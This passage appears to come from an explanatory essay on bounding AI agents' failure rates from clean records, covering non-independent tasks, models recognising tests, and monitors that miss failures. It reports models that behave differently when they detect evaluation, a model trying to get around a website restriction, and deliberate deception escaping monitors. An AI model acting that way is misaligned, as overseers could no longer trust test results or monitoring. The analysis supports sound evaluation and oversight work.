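| Tasks without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

Statisticians call this a 95% confidence bound. If the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on how probable different rates were beforehand.

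An agent that has completed 10,000 tasks without a failure could still fail 300 times in its next million. That would probably be acceptable if each failure were a misplaced comma, but not if each one deleted a patient file. To show that such deletions happen less than once in a million tasks, a hospital would need about three million tasks without one.

The bound also assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose the 10,000 tasks came in 50 batches of 200 nearly identical forms, and the agent handles either all the forms in a batch correctly or none of them. The hospital has then seen only 50 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 6%. Agents often repeat similar work, so the number of tasks a company advertises may be far larger than the number of independent trials to use in the formula.

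Nor does the bound automatically carry over to a new version of the model or to harder tasks.

### Models that recognise tests

Tests can mislead in the same way if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model fails 1% of real tasks but never fails a task it recognises as a test. If it recognises all of 10,000 tests, it will pass every one, and the tester will put its failure rate below 0.03%, when the true rate is more than 30 times as high.

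If the model recognised only 90% of the tests, it would probably fail about 10 of the remaining 1,000, and the tester would notice. So even a modest number of unrecognised tests is valuable if they resemble real tasks. But the tester can't identify these tests by asking the model, because a model trying to pass would have reason to deny recognising any test.

Models can often tell tests from real use. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Opus 4.8 distinguished evaluations from deployment data with 79% accuracy when asked to, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

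A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. To check for this, Anthropic now has an investigator examine the model's activations during audits, and a judge then scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

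According to cheema, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a model that thinks it is being tested might behave better to impress the testers, or take more risks because it believes nobody can get hurt. A reader who knows only the 43% figure can't tell whether the audit makes the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

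Discarding the recognised tests wouldn't solve the problem, because the tests that matter most, such as those that give a model a chance to deceive its developers, may also be the most obviously artificial. If a model passed 10,000 independent tests and recognised 43% of them, the other 5,700 would still give a bound of about 0.05%, but they could consist mainly of routine tasks in which misconduct was never likely.

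Anthropic measured the effect in Opus 4.8 more directly, by weakening the activity that seems to represent awareness of a test. The model's behaviour changed moderately: it deceived somewhat more and omitted important information more often. However, weakening one meaningless control pattern reduced the model's remarks about being tested about as much as weakening the patterns under study, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from removing awareness and how much from disturbing the model.

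Awareness of tests also complicates the UK institute's most encouraging result. In its replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. The newer models may behave better in general, or only when they suspect a test. The institute could compare runs in which a model mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

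### Failures that nobody detected

Deployment largely avoids this problem because the tasks are real, although an agent may still know that someone is monitoring it. Deployment also reveals behavior that nobody thought to test for. Early users of Opus 4.8 told Anthropic that the model had a strange habit of telling them to go to bed. Anthropic's monitors found that the model sometimes tried to get around a restriction on which websites it could reach.

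Real incidents can also lead a developer to revise a reassuring assessment. In its September card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

Unlike someone who only observes a system, an experimenter often knows the right answer in advance and can change one condition while keeping the others the same. If an agent's recorded failures fall from 2% to 1% after an update, the update may have helped, or users may have given the agent easier tasks that month. Giving both versions the same tasks would show which explanation is right.

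Observation also misses every failure that nobody detects. Suppose people or monitors catch a fraction *d* of an agent's failures. After *n* independent tasks with no recorded failure, the bound on the true rate is about

3 / (n × d)

For 10,000 tasks, this is 0.03% if they catch every failure, 0.3% if they catch one in ten, and 3% if they catch one in a hundred. If they might be catching none, the record puts no upper bound on the failure rate.

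The same applies to rates that developers publish. Anthropic reported attempts to get around the website restriction in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The true rate is below 0.02% if its monitors catch half of such attempts, but could be close to 1% if they catch one in a hundred.

A company can estimate *d* by planting failures, as with the law firm's invented emails, or by comparing two monitors. Suppose one monitor catches 20 failures, the other catches 15, and both catch the same 12. The second monitor has caught 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If it catches 60% of all failures, its 15 catches mean there were about 25 in total. The two monitors together caught 23, so about two escaped both.

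This calculation works only if the second monitor is no more likely to miss a failure that the first missed than one that the first caught. Two language models may well miss the same failures. If there were another 100 that neither could recognise, the estimate would still be 25. Planted failures, like planted hints, cover only the kinds that somebody thought of.

The problem is worst for deliberate concealment. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Opus 4.8 had found no overtly malicious actions and no strategic deception over long periods. A model that successfully deceived the company would have produced the same finding. Researchers could train a model to deceive and count how often the monitors catch it, to estimate *d* for that kind of deception. But a more capable model might use a kind they hadn't tested, and they couldn't tell how often it did so from clean transcripts, however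 many they had.
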